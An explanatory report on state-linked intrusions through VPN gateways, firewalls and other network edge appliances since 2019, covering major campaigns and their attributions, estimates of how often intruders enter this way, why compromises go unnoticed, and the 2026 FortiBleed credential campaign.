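# State intrusions through VPNs, firewalls and other network edge appliances

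## What edge appliances are and how states came to target them

Most organisations put specialised machines at the border between their own network and the internet, such as firewalls that block unwanted traffic, gateways that let staff connect from home, and filters for incoming mail. Since about 2019, groups working for states have increasingly broken into organisations through flaws in these machines. Their victims include government departments, defence firms, telephone companies and technology firms. An intruder who takes over a border machine does not need an employee to open a malicious attachment, and starts from a position that other systems on the network tend to trust. AI developers use the same kinds of machine, and an intruder could take their models by copying the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are stored in ordinary files.

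An edge appliance is a device, or a virtual machine doing the same job, that sits between an organisation's network and the internet. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines edge devices as equipment on the boundary of a network that outsiders can reach from the public internet. The agencies include load balancers, firewalls, routers and VPN gateways. They warn in particular about end-of-support devices, whose makers no longer supply security updates.

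Makers sell most edge appliances as sealed products, so customers can change the settings but cannot access the underlying operating system. The security company TrendAI explains that these devices therefore cannot run an endpoint agent, the software that records and blocks suspicious activity on laptops and servers.

A state intruder is a group that a government, a security company or a court has linked to a state. That link is always a judgement, so it matters who made it.

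### Why strangers can reach them

A VPN (virtual private network) gateway lets remote staff into the internal network through an encrypted connection. The most important kind in this history is the SSL VPN, which uses the same sort of encryption as a secure website and often needs only a browser. Staff connect from homes and hotels, whose internet addresses can't be listed in advance, so the login page has to be reachable from anywhere on the internet.

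A firewall compares traffic with a list of rules and passes or drops it. It has to read at least part of a message from an unknown sender before dropping it, but this alone exposes fairly little code to attackers. Features that makers have added, such as the SSL VPN built into Fortinet's FortiGate firewall, expose more. Most firewalls also have a web page for administrators, which some customers leave open to the internet.

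A load balancer spreads the visitors to a website or application over several servers, so it must accept requests from the public. It usually decrypts each request to decide where to send it, which requires holding the site's private keys. Citrix's NetScaler is a load balancer that can also serve as a VPN gateway.

A mail gateway receives email ahead of the mail server and screens it for spam and malicious files. It has to accept messages from unknown senders and unpack attachments to inspect them. Remote-support appliances, which IT staff use to access and repair distant computers, are a less familiar kind of edge appliance that became important in 2026.

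All of these appliances run some code that handles a stranger's data before any password check. An attacker can exploit a flaw in that code without having an account. Requiring a second login factor does not help, because the attack happens before login.

### One remote login

Suppose an engineer at home wants a document from a company file server. Her laptop contacts the gateway's public address, and the two machines agree on encryption. The gateway proves its identity with a private key that it stores. At this point, it has not yet identified who is connecting.

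She types her user name and password, and usually a one-time code. Encryption protects them on their way across the internet, but it ends at the gateway, whose software handles the password in readable form. To check it, the gateway queries the company's central directory of accounts, typically through a service account whose own password sits in the gateway's settings. (Some companies hand the login to a separate identity service. The gateway then receives a signed confirmation and never handles the password.)

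If the check succeeds, the gateway issues a session token, a piece of data that proves she has already logged in. The laptop sends the token with every later request, and the gateway accepts it without the password or one-time code because it has already checked both. The gateway then decrypts her traffic and passes it to the file server. Unless the connection between the laptop and the file server has its own encryption, software on the gateway can read the document as it passes through.

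In *Infiltrating Corporate Intranet Like NSA*, Tsai and Chang (2019), two researchers at the Taiwanese security firm DEVCORE, showed how much sensitive data SSL VPN gateways store. On FortiGate, they found a file that held session tokens, user names, network addresses and plaintext passwords. On a Pulse Secure gateway, they could extract private keys, plaintext passwords from recent logins, and the cookies that kept users logged in to outside services such as Google and Dropbox. They also noted that almost every SSL VPN can make a laptop run a chosen program when it connects, so an attacker who controls the gateway can also take control of staff computers.

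The researchers tested the attack on Twitter, which had still not installed Pulse Secure's update 30 days after its release. They could not log in with the recovered passwords alone, because Twitter required a second factor, but they got in with stored session tokens. Twitter paid them a reward of $20,160.

### Precedents before 2019

Intelligence agencies had targeted these devices for years. In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published an internal catalogue from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that offered implants for firewalls made by Cisco, Juniper and Huawei. An implant is malicious code that an intruder leaves on a device to keep access or collect data. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools online for breaking into firewalls from Cisco, Fortinet and other makers. The Russian security company Kaspersky matched the code to that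 of a group it called the Equation Group, which specialists widely believe to be part of the NSA. Cisco confirmed that one of the tools exploited a flaw the company had not known about.

In May 2018 the US Justice Department attributed malicious code on hundreds of thousands of home and small-office routers to APT28, a group that Western governments place in Russian military intelligence. Tsai and Chang chose their title with the American case in mind, and one of their slides read "even NSA is hunting bugs on SSL VPN".

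### What changed in 2019

Tsai and Chang chose SSL VPNs because companies of every size relied on them and few people examined them. A handful of vendors supplied most of the market, and each gateway had to be reachable from the internet and gave direct access to the internal network. The researchers counted the publicly recorded high-severity flaws for each maker: 159 for Cisco, 50 for F5, 26 for Palo Alto, 17 for Citrix, 13 for Fortinet and 6 for Pulse Secure. They then examined products from the two makers with the fewest, Fortinet and Pulse Secure, which together had more than 530,000 gateways on the internet, about 480,000 of them from Fortinet. In both products they found a way for an outsider with no account to take full control, so the low counts probably reflected how few people had looked for flaws.

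The first flaw that Tsai and Chang published was in a third product, Palo Alto's gateway. *Attacking SSL VPN* (Tsai and Chang, 2019) described it on 17 July 2019, with Uber as the test case. Palo Alto had already found and fixed the flaw but had not issued an advisory or given it a public reference number. The company told the researchers that it did not assign such numbers to flaws it discovered internally. Its customers had an update available but no particular reason to think it urgent.

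Pulse Secure, by contrast, released updates and an advisory on 24 April, about a month after the researchers reported their findings on 22 March, and reminded customers on 26 June to install them. Customers had had more than three months to do so when the two researchers gave their talk at the Black Hat conference in August. The warnings that followed concerned known flaws, for which patches already existed, rather than zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor has released a patch.

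Those warnings came quickly. On 28 August the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported widespread exploitation attempts in its alert *Active exploitation of VPN vulnerabilities*, and said the Black Hat talk had heightened interest. Britain's NCSC followed in early October with *APTs exploiting multiple vulnerabilities in several VPN products used worldwide* (2019). An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled group that pursues its targets over a long time, usually for a state. The NCSC listed government, military, academic, business and healthcare victims, and thought that hundreds of British machines might be vulnerable. On 4 October CISA passed the warning on to American administrators in *Vulnerabilities Exploited in Multiple VPN Applications* (2019).

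Three days later, the NSA's *Mitigating Recent VPN Vulnerabilities* (2019) attributed attacks on Pulse Secure and Fortinet gateways to several "nation state" groups without naming a country. By then, anyone could download working attack code for the Pulse Secure flaws for free. The NSA added that passwords stolen before an update would still work after it, so owners should reset them before reconnecting the device.

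In its memo *APT groups are exploiting vulnerabilities in various VPN products* (2019), CERT-EU, the security team of the EU institutions, could identify only one of the groups. It said Microsoft's analysts had found that a group they called Manganese, also known as APT5, had been using the flaws since July or August. According to a profile by the security company FireEye, which the memo repeated, the group had been active since at least 2007 and was particularly interested in telecommunications and technology firms and in satellite communications.

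The researchers' publications most likely increased the number of attackers, though a group as capable as APT5 may not have needed them. The Canadian alert suggests that the researchers contributed to the attacks, and CERT-EU also noted that the talk came shortly before anyone detected attacks. But Microsoft's dating allows for exploitation before the talk. Pulse Secure's patch had also been public since April, and a skilled group can compare the old software with the new to work out what the company fixed.

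### The main campaigns, 2019 to late 2026

Later state intruders relied more on zero-days and on implants written for one make of appliance. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crafted Custom Malware for Fortinet Zero-Day* describes an early example, custom malware for FortiGate firewalls. Mandiant, an incident-response company that is now part of Google, attributed the malware to a group apparently based in China.

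The 2026 attack on BeyondTrust's remote-support appliances shows how far the practice has come. *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company began looking for a flaw on 27 September, after news of an attack on another maker's edge appliances, and that a warning from Mandiant added to the suspicion. BeyondTrust's engineers traced exploitation back to 29 August, almost seven weeks before the company announced a patch in mid-October. The intruders obtained every credential the appliance stored. They also achieved persistence, the ability of an implant to survive reboots and settings resets, by altering files that neither measure removes.

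Mandiant blamed the BeyondTrust zero-day attacks on a group that Google calls Armory Castle, formerly UNC5221, which had previously compromised customers of Ivanti and Citrix (Kapko, 2026, *Prolific Chinese espionage group exploits BeyondTrust zero-day*). In November Google's analysts reported that, after entering through BeyondTrust appliances, the group had exploited a second zero-day for at least two months, this one in the software that manages a company's virtual servers (Jones, 2026, *Chinese espionage group targets critical flaw in VMware vCenter*). Google had confirmed only a small number of victims but expected more.

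Two other cases came to light that autumn. In *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)*, Zorz (2026) reported that Mandiant's technology chief suspected state-sponsored groups of the first attacks on one of two NetScaler zero-days. In *Exploited Fortinet Bug Linked to Stealthy FortiGate Implant in Telecom Hack*, Arghire (2026) described an implant at a telecommunications organisation.

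| When | Product | Who blamed whom | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–October 2019 | Pulse Secure, Fortinet and Palo Alto VPNs | Microsoft: APT5, as CERT-EU reported; the NSA: several states' groups | Government, military, academic, business, health |
| 2019–2020 | Pulse Secure, Citrix, F5 | CISA and FBI: a group based in Iran | US government, IT, health, finance, media |
| 2020 | Citrix, Pulse Secure, Fortinet | UK, US and Canada: APT29, Russian intelligence | Developers of COVID-19 vaccines |
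| 2020–2021 | Pulse Secure VPNs | Mandiant: groups it suspected of working for China | Defence firms, government, finance |
| 2021–2023 | Fortinet devices, small-office routers | Microsoft, US and allies: Volt Typhoon, China | US critical infrastructure |
| From October 2022 | Fortinet firewalls | Mandiant: a group in China, as Dark Reading reported; Dutch intelligence: a Chinese state group | Governments, an African IT provider, defence firms |
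| 2022–2023 | Barracuda mail gateways | Mandiant: UNC4841, working for China | Government agencies and companies |
| December 2022 | Citrix load balancers | NSA: APT5 | Not published |
| From December 2023 | Ivanti VPNs | Mandiant: UNC5221 | Government, military, telecoms, defence, technology |
| Late 2023–2025 | Cisco firewalls | Cisco: a state-sponsored group, no country named | Governments |
| 2024–2025 | Cisco routers | US government: Salt Typhoon, China | Telecoms companies |
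| December 2024–March 2025 | Ivanti VPNs | TrendAI: China-aligned groups | Several sectors and countries |
| June–August 2025 | Citrix NetScaler | TrendAI: China-aligned groups | Not listed |
| December 2025–February 2026 | Fortinet FortiGate | TrendAI: China-aligned groups | Not listed |
| August–October 2026 | BeyondTrust remote support | Mandiant: Armory Castle (UNC5221), China, as Greig reported | Not named |
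| September 2026 | Citrix NetScaler | Mandiant: suspected state-sponsored groups, as Zorz reported | Dozens of organisations in government, finance, education, telecoms, law |
| Made public October 2026 | Fortinet FortiGate | "State-sponsored" attackers, as Arghire reported | A telecoms organisation |

China accounts for most of the rows in the table. TrendAI attributes at least seven of the ten campaigns on its own list, which covers the period since 2024, to China. These counts may be skewed, because the companies and agencies that publish such findings are mostly Western or allied with the West, and their reports seldom cover operations by Western agencies. TrendAI also notes that its list includes only publicly known campaigns.

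### How groups get their names, and how far to trust them

Security companies group break-ins that share malware, rented servers or working habits into clusters, and give each cluster a label. Google labels a new cluster with the letters UNC, for "uncategorised", and a number. UNC5221 was at first only a label for activity that analysts thought belonged together. Analysts may also split what a victim experiences as one crime. In 2025 one cluster stole company data by telephone fraud, and extortion notes arrived much later. Because of the delay, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the theft and the extortion separate numbers, UNC6040 and UNC6240.

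Groups that analysts knew better used to get an APT number, such as APT5. In July 2026 Google began to replace both kinds of label with two-word names, in which the second word shows the category: Castle for China, Relic for Russia, Ion for Iran and Neptune for North Korea. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) lists APT5 as Basalt Castle. Microsoft uses weather terms, with Typhoon for China, as in Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Manganese comes from an older Microsoft scheme based on chemical elements. TrendAI calls Salt Typhoon Earth Estries.

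Google's analysts acknowledge that different organisations' names for hacking groups can rarely be matched exactly, because no two organisations see the same activity. One name can therefore cover slightly different sets of break-ins depending on who uses it, as Tarre (2026) points out in *Google rolls out new naming system for cyber threat actors*. BleepingComputer's *BeyondTrust patches zero-day exploited in attacks since August* (2026) lists Armory Castle, UNC5221 and Warp Panda among its keywords. The first two are successive Google names for one cluster of activity. Warp Panda is the security company CrowdStrike's name and may not cover exactly the same intrusions.

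Researchers sometimes disagree about who carried out an intrusion as well as what to call the group. TrendAI has examined incidents that others attributed to Kimsuky, a North Korean group, and thinks UNC5221 was more likely responsible, which would shift the blame to another country. It also believes that UNC5221, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon share tools and divide up targets. Its evidence for this, mainly similar targets and methods, would also fit groups that work separately towards the same state's priorities.

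China denies the accusations. In reports published in 2024, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that US intelligence agencies had invented Volt Typhoon. Chinese authorities also accuse the United States of breaking into Chinese networks. Outsiders can rarely settle such a dispute from published evidence, because companies and agencies release malware samples and server addresses much more readily than the evidence that connects a group to a government.

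## Estimating how often intruders enter this way

No government or company appears to publish the share of state intrusions that begin at an edge appliance. Several organisations publish similar figures, but some of these organisations count flaws, some count the break-ins that clients hired them to investigate, and some count confirmed thefts of data. One flaw can let intruders into a single organisation or into hundreds, so the share of flaws that are in edge appliances can be very different from the share of break-ins that begin there.

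### Counting zero-days

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The count comes from Google's threat intelligence group, which combines its own research with published reports. Each flaw is counted once, regardless of how many organisations attackers used it against. Known flaws are excluded, so a count like this would not include the 2019 attacks on Pulse Secure gateways that owners had not updated.

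Of the 90 zero-days, 47 were in products for individual users, such as phones and browsers, and 43 were in products for organisations. Security and networking products accounted for 21 of those 43. Fourteen of the 90 (about 16%) were classified as edge device zero-days, a category that overlaps with security and networking products.

The share is much larger for state intruders: just over half of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues attributed to state espionage groups were in edge and security devices. The two figures are shares of different totals. The full set of 90 zero-days includes many flaws in phones and browsers, the main interest of commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments. In 2025 Google attributed more zero-days to these vendors than to states' own espionage groups, for the first time since it began keeping track. The state espionage total excludes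 the vendors' zero-days, as well as those used by criminals and those that nobody could attribute. The larger share also includes flaws in security products that may not sit at the edge of a network.

The counting rule adds to the difference because each flaw counts separately. Attackers sometimes have to exploit three or more flaws in a row to take over a modern phone, while a single flaw in a gateway can be enough to get in.

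The figure for states is probably based on a small number of zero-days. Google attributed at least 10 to groups linked to China, more than for any other state, and none to North Korea. If the total for all states were 12, "just over half" would mean seven, and the share would fall below half if Google reclassified two of those seven. The figure is still the best published evidence of which products states use their zero-days against, but it doesn't measure how many organisations they entered.

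### Counting investigations

Incident-response companies come closer to counting break-ins. Mandiant found that the intruder had exploited a flaw in 32% of its 2025 investigations with a known entry route. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, came next at 11%. In 10% of cases, the intruder took over access that another group had gained in an earlier break-in. Stolen credentials accounted for 9% and email phishing for 6%.

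The 32% covers flaws in any kind of product. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, which companies use to run operations, manage finances and store documents. Many of these servers can be reached from the internet, but they run applications that hold a company's data and do not sit between two networks as edge appliances do. A year earlier, edge products led Mandiant's list, with flaws in Palo Alto and Ivanti VPN gateways at the top.

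A ranking of single flaws places a product high when many groups exploit one flaw in it at once. Attacks on edge appliances in 2025 were spread across several makers, including Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti and Citrix, so the ranking is not evidence that intruders lost interest in these devices. Ten gateway flaws with three cases each would add up to 30 break-ins, but each flaw would rank below an SAP flaw with ten cases.

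The list does show that states had good alternatives to edge appliances. At least four groups exploited the SAP flaw before a patch existed. Six more did so afterwards, several of them suspected of spying for China. A suspected Chinese espionage group and a gang that deployed ransomware both exploited the SharePoint flaw. Only the Oracle campaign looks purely criminal, and Mandiant links it to FIN11, a group known for extortion.

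The 32% excludes some entries through edge appliances. An intruder who logs in to a VPN gateway with a stolen password enters through the appliance without exploiting any flaw in it. Under Mandiant's definitions, that case belongs with stolen credentials.

The mix also varies between the firms that investigate break-ins. Rapid7 found that 43.9% of its 2025 incidents began with a valid account that had no second login factor, and only 24.6% with an exploited flaw. Differences in the firms' customers and categories probably explain much of the gap between its figures and Mandiant's. Mandiant's 32% is a reasonable starting point for an estimate, but another firm's cases could have given a noticeably different one.

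### A worked estimate from breach data

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers far more cases, with over 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Its contributors include police forces, insurers, law firms and forensic companies. An incident counts as a breach only if data demonstrably reached someone who should not have had it, so a firewall intrusion does not count if nobody can show that the intruder took anything.

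This estimate uses figures from the previous edition, which covered 12,195 breaches between November 2023 and October 2024, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In that edition, 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, and 22% of the exploitation hit VPNs and other edge devices, according to DomainTools' review. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that 4.4% of breaches, or 44 in every 1,000, began with an exploited flaw in an edge device.

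The share of all breaches is slightly lower than 4.4%, because Verizon calculates entry routes only for deliberate attacks from outside and leaves out breaches that staff caused by mistake or by misusing their access. Because the published percentages are rounded, the 4.4% figure could be anything from 4.2% to 4.6%. The multiplication also assumes that the 22% holds for all the breaches counted in the 20%, including any in which investigators could not tell which product the attacker exploited.

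The same method gives other answers when the question changes:

| What it estimates | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entry through a flaw in an edge device, 2025 edition | 20% × 22% | 4.4% |
| Entry through a flaw in a web application, 2025 edition | 20% × 42% | 8.4% |
| Entry through a flaw in an edge device, if the 22% still held in the 2026 edition | 31% × 22% | 6.8% |
| Use of a VPN in a complex break-in, by flaw or stolen password, 2026 edition | 61% × 16% | about 10% |

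The 31% is Verizon's new figure for breaches that began with an exploited flaw. The most exploited flaws of 2025 were in business servers, so the share of these breaches that came through edge devices may well have fallen below 22%, which would make 6.8% too high. The last row starts from the 61% of breaches that Verizon classes as complex break-ins, and VPNs were a route in for around 16% of those. The result, about 10% of all breaches, includes intruders who simply logged in and is more than double the original estimate.

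The 2026 edition also directly counts attacks on network devices, a category that includes firewalls and routers. These devices featured in 5% of the breaches where investigators knew what equipment the attacker had affected, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Eclypsium (2026), which sells security products for such equipment, attributes part of this rise to a change in how Verizon codes its cases. Verizon did move remote-access cases from the server category to the network device category, but it also notes that the 2025 edition gave the earlier year's figure as only 0.3%. Verizon therefore probably recalculated that figure under the new rule, which raised it from 0.3% to 1.5% and made it comparable with the 5%, though the report's wording leaves a little doubt. Verizon calls the increase significant even with the coding change.

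Verizon's collection of breaches also nearly doubled between the two editions, which is harder to correct for. The analysts recruited more contributors and gathered more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. A few big campaigns against network devices could account for much of the rise.

The recalculated 1.5% is also hard to reconcile with the 4.4% estimate for the same period. If flaws in edge devices began 4.4% of breaches, network devices should be involved in at least roughly that share. The two percentages have different bases, and the analysts may have coded some gateways as servers, but nothing published shows whether this explains the gap. Any such estimate is best treated as uncertain by a factor of about three.

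Some coverage of the 2026 edition gives a much higher number. Cybele Software's *DBIR 2026* says in its headline that edge exploits account for 22% of breaches, and it describes a jump from 3% to 22%. The 2025 edition reported that jump, but in the share of exploitation that hit edge devices. As a share of all breaches, 22% is five times too high.

A sentence in the 2026 edition could lead readers to a similar mistake. In the chapter on small businesses, Verizon's analysts link 29% of breaches to unpatched flaws in edge devices. But they also report that only 26% of small-business breaches began with an exploited flaw in any kind of product. The 29% is more likely the share of breaches in which attackers exploited any flaw at any stage.

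### Whether the shift is real

All these figures are used to support a common claim that intruders have moved towards edge appliances since about 2019. Many more people searched these products for flaws and signs of intruders after Tsai and Chang's work, and some of the recorded increase must come from their efforts. Searching uncovers real attacks that had been hidden, as it did at BeyondTrust, so it can make a steady level of activity look like a rising one.

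Google's zero-day counts look more like a high plateau than a continuing climb. Charrier and colleagues found that yearly totals have stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years, above the level before 2021. The share affecting products for organisations rose slightly, from 46% in 2024 to 48% in 2025. The number attributed to groups linked to China was 12 in 2023, five in 2024 and at least 10 in 2025. One category's share can also rise because another category shrinks. Browsers fell below 10% of zero-days in 2025, which Charrier and colleagues credit partly to better browser security and partly to attackers who hide their work better.

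Investigations depend less on researchers' interests, because they usually start after an organisation learns of a break-in. Exploited flaws have been the most common entry route in Mandiant's cases for six years running. This is evidence of a lasting shift towards exploitation, but the ranking covers every kind of product, not just edge appliances.

Poor detection is a reason to think that edge appliances' real share of intrusions is higher than the published one, and also a reason to be wary of reported growth. Most edge devices cannot run an endpoint agent, and Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 is too low for that reason. The same weakness distorts figures that cover only cases with a known entry route. Suppose that 20 of 100 intrusions came through edge appliances, and that investigators could establish the route in half of those but in 80% of the others. They would then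 know the route in 74 cases, 10 of them through an edge appliance, so the published share would be about 14% instead of 20%. If investigators later became better at examining the devices, the published share would rise towards 20% without any change in what intruders did.

A more serious problem is that Verizon's figures combine criminals and states. State-affiliated groups appear in only about 15% of the breaches, while 48% involve ransomware. Criminals also value remote access. Verizon examined 876 offers from brokers who sell entry to already compromised networks, and 44% were for VPN access. The rise from 1.5% to 5% could therefore have happened without any change in what states do.

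The balance between criminal and state attackers also varies greatly with the source of the data. Espionage was a motive in 36% of breaches in Asia and the Pacific but only 3% in North America. Verizon attributes the high proportion of state-affiliated attackers in Asia partly to regional politics and partly to which organisations there send it data.

Google's attributed cases and the campaigns since 2019 are good evidence that states favour edge appliances when they use zero-days. States probably also exploit these devices more than they did before 2019, though part of the apparent increase comes from more searching for such attacks. The evidence for growth during 2025 is mainly Verizon's figure for network devices, and most of the attackers behind that figure were probably criminals.

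### What the figures mean for a technology firm

High-tech companies made up 17% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, more than any other sector. We can't tell from that share how likely a technology firm is to have a break-in, or whether it faces a higher risk than a bank, without also knowing how many firms in each sector had no break-in and how readily they hire Mandiant.

States have particular reasons to enter technology firms. Google attributes a 2025 campaign using BRICKSTORM malware to spies linked to China. The intruders went after technology companies' intellectual property. Charrier and colleagues say this may have included source code, which could help the intruders find new zero-days in those companies' products. Mandiant also describes a group, which it suspects is part of UNC5221, that broke into an online software provider and used that access to reach the provider's customers,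 including a US government body.

Even so, most break-ins at such a firm will probably be criminal. Among breaches with a known motive, Verizon found espionage in 16% of those in the information sector, which includes software publishers, and 5% of those in professional services, which includes research companies. An AI developer could fall into either sector. A security team that looks only at the average incident will plan mainly for criminals and may give edge appliances too little weight.

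By a rough estimate, about 16% of state intrusions, or roughly one in six, begin with an exploited flaw in an edge appliance. The estimate multiplies Mandiant's 32%, a proxy for how often state intruders get in by exploiting a flaw, by Google's "just over half", a proxy for how often that flaw is in an edge appliance.

This calculation rests on three large assumptions: that states are no more likely than other attackers to exploit flaws, that known flaws are distributed in the same way as zero-days, and that each zero-day led to a similar number of break-ins. Using Verizon's 22% instead of Google's half lowers the estimate to 7%. But Verizon found that only about a quarter of espionage incidents involved deceiving staff, so states may rely on exploits more than the average attacker does. If they exploited flaws in half of their intrusions, the estimate would rise to 25%. Logins with stolen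 VPN passwords would add to any of these figures.

To work out its yearly risk, the firm also needs an estimate of how likely a state is to get in by any route. If the security team put that chance at 10% a year, a share of 16% would mean a 1.6% yearly chance of a state intrusion through an edge appliance, or about 8% over five years. The 10% is only an illustration, and it could be far too low for a firm that has something several governments want.

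Getting rid of every edge appliance would reduce the risk by less than a sixth. A criminal who finds one company's gateway closed can move on to another company, but a state that wants a particular firm's data will look for another way in, perhaps through a business server or an employee. The estimate is more useful for deciding how to divide money and staff time among the possible routes. If edge appliances account for one intrusion in six, they deserve a substantial share of both, but not at the expense of work on phishing, stolen accounts and business applications.

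A firm can get a better estimate than the average by considering its own equipment. It can reasonably plan with a lower figure if it has no SSL VPN and keeps its administrators' pages off the internet, but should plan with a higher one if it runs gateways from several makers that anyone on the internet can reach.

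## Assessing what makes a device attractive to an intruder

Average risk is a poor guide to any particular gateway, so a security team has to work out what an intruder would gain by controlling that device and how likely anyone would be to notice. The gain depends on which passwords the device stores, which traffic crosses it, and where it can send traffic of its own. The chance of detection depends on whether the device can run an endpoint agent, what it logs and where, whether its owner can inspect its files and memory, and how often it restarts.

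### Whether anyone would notice

An endpoint agent can notice one program changing another's memory, and it reports to a central system that an intruder on the machine doesn't control. Most edge appliances can't run such an agent, and Mandiant's account of UNC5221's attacks in 2025 shows how much that helps an intruder. After exploiting a zero-day in a VPN gateway, the group loaded a small program that ran only in memory and planted an implant inside the gateway's web server. The implant acted only on messages that began with a certain marker, running the code hidden in them. Other traffic passed through as before, so the gateway seemed to work normally. An endpoint agent might well have recorded the change to the web server's memory.

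A vulnerability scanner reads a device's version number and looks up the flaws that the maker has published for that version. As Eclypsium points out, an implant or an extra administrator account leaves the version number unchanged, so a compromised device can pass the scan as fully patched.

Network devices mostly log which address contacted which other address, and when. Records of the commands each administrator ran would be better evidence of misuse, but Mandiant finds that devices usually keep these in local storage, if at all. An intruder with administrator rights can delete anything there. Google describes an intruder who took over a Cisco system for managing the links between a company's offices, then deleted the malicious files, undid the configuration changes and ran a script to confirm that no traces remained. Logs that a device had already copied to another server would survive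 such a clean-up.

If a device keeps its logs for only a short time, evidence that would expose an intruder can disappear even if the intruder deletes nothing. SentinelOne's *FortiGate Edge Intrusions* describes break-ins that the security company investigated in early 2026. One probably began in late November 2025 and went unnoticed until February 2026. By then, the firewall's logs no longer went back far enough to show how the intruder had got in.

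An investigator can copy a suspect server's disk and memory and study both. Appliance makers give owners much less access to their devices. The devices also have little storage, most of which holds settings and essential programs, so Mandiant's investigators often find few traces. Some makers supply an integrity checker, but one that only compares files with a list will not find an implant that exists only in memory.

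An implant that runs only in memory disappears when the device restarts. This offers little protection if nobody restarts the device for a year, and owners often delay restarting because it cuts off everyone who depends on the connection. An intruder on a rarely restarted device doesn't need persistence, and so never has to write a file that someone might find. Restarting also destroys any evidence in memory, and some implants alter the start-up files so that they load again.

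### What the device stores and carries

A device that logs in to another system has to present the actual password. A gateway that queries the company's directory therefore stores its service account's password in a form it can decrypt, and anyone who has both the stored file and the key can decrypt it too. A device that only checks other people's passwords can instead store a hash, the output of a one-way calculation, and repeat the calculation on whatever the user types.

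FortiGate firewalls store directory passwords in their configuration files, under encryption that SentinelOne describes as reversible. Eclypsium says every installation used the same default key unless the owner set a private one, so an intruder who obtained a file could decrypt the passwords in it. The flaw has a severity score of only 3.2 out of 10, so teams that patch in order of severity would put it near the bottom of their list, even though it can give an intruder who controls one firewall an account on the internal network.

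Two of SentinelOne's cases show how much an intruder's access to the rest of the network depends on which account the owner has given the device. In the break-in that began in November, the intruder probably recovered the password of an ordinary service account and used it to add two computers to the company's directory. By default, Windows lets a standard account add up to ten. The intruder then had to scan the network for further access, which raised alarms and ended the attack. In the other case, the firewall's configuration probably contained an administrator's credentials. Within ten minutes of creating an account on the firewall, the intruder was logging in to several servers as a domain administrator, with control over the company's Windows accounts and computers. The intruder later copied the database of password hashes for those accounts and probably uploaded it.

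SentinelOne did not name a group in either case, but thought the first looked like the work of a broker who breaks in and sells the access. State intruders use the same method. Mandiant found that UNC5221 took valid credentials from the configuration files of compromised appliances and used them to log in to the VPN, which looks much like an employee connecting from home.

An intruder can also collect passwords from the traffic that crosses a device. Mandiant describes how UNC5807, a group it links to China and considers generally consistent with Salt Typhoon, did this in the telecommunications sector. Network devices usually include a packet-capture tool, which saves copies of passing traffic so engineers can diagnose faults. UNC5807 turned it on and searched the copies for passwords that older protocols send without encryption. It used those passwords to log in to other devices until it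 reached one that carried sensitive data, which it also captured.

The group then moved the captured data to devices at the edge of the network, where there was less monitoring, and uploaded it from there. It also created its own administrator accounts on the devices and opened remote access on unusual ports. Most of these steps used the product's built-in features, so there was little malware for a defender to find.

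An intruder who controls a router can read little of an encrypted connection that passes through it, such as one between a laptop and a file server. An SSL VPN gateway or a load balancer exposes much more, because encryption usually ends there. The owner needs to know which connections, including those administrators use, have their own encryption beyond that point.

### FortiBleed

In mid-June 2026 the researcher Volodymyr "Bob" Diachenko found a server that a group of attackers had left open to the internet. It held a large collection of logins for Fortinet firewalls and VPN gateways. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed* dates the start of the campaign to February 2026 at the latest, and its name for the campaign is now widely used.

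The attackers began with passwords from earlier Fortinet leaks and from malware on office computers. They tried these on FortiGate devices across the internet, making about 1.16 billion login attempts against more than 320,000 targets, according to Eclypsium. On devices that let them in, they copied the configuration and captured passing traffic. Their software extracted passwords, hashes and session tokens from this material, and they used rented graphics processors to try to crack the hashes. They could then try each recovered password on other firewalls and inside the victim's network. Arctic Wolf, a security company that analysed the tools, found a log of one completed theft of 121 gigabytes from file servers.

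Published counts of the affected devices range from about 30,000 to almost 87,000, mainly because the sources counted different things at different times. Arctic Wolf reported an early SOCRadar figure of 30,791 devices for which the attackers had confirmed working logins. The security company Hudson Rock counted 73,932 firewall web addresses in the data. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre reported about 75,000 addresses in the data, with working logins for perhaps 30,000 devices or more. SOCRadar later obtained a larger collection of 86,644 entries, all of which it describes as verified logins.

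Government figures follow the same two larger counts. In *Fortinet FortiGate Vulnerabilities* (2026), the US Coast Guard and the FBI cite a CISA estimate of 74,000 devices. A month later, the FBI and the Secret Service gave a total of more than 86,000, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*. The difference between these figures is therefore poor evidence that another 12,000 firewalls were compromised in that month.

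SOCRadar's page seems to mix two of its datasets. It lists 6,599 entries for the most common user name, or 21.43% of the total, which implies about 30,800 entries overall. Its finding that generic and built-in accounts made up most of the stolen logins therefore appears to describe the early collection, and may not hold for all 86,644 entries.

Eclypsium's claim that the campaign reached about half of all internet-facing FortiGates also needs care. Eclypsium compared the 73,932 addresses with the number of devices visible in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, which would make the total about 148,000. But Eclypsium also says the attackers tried more than 320,000 targets. Less than a quarter of those had leaked logins, and SOCRadar's early count covers about 10%.

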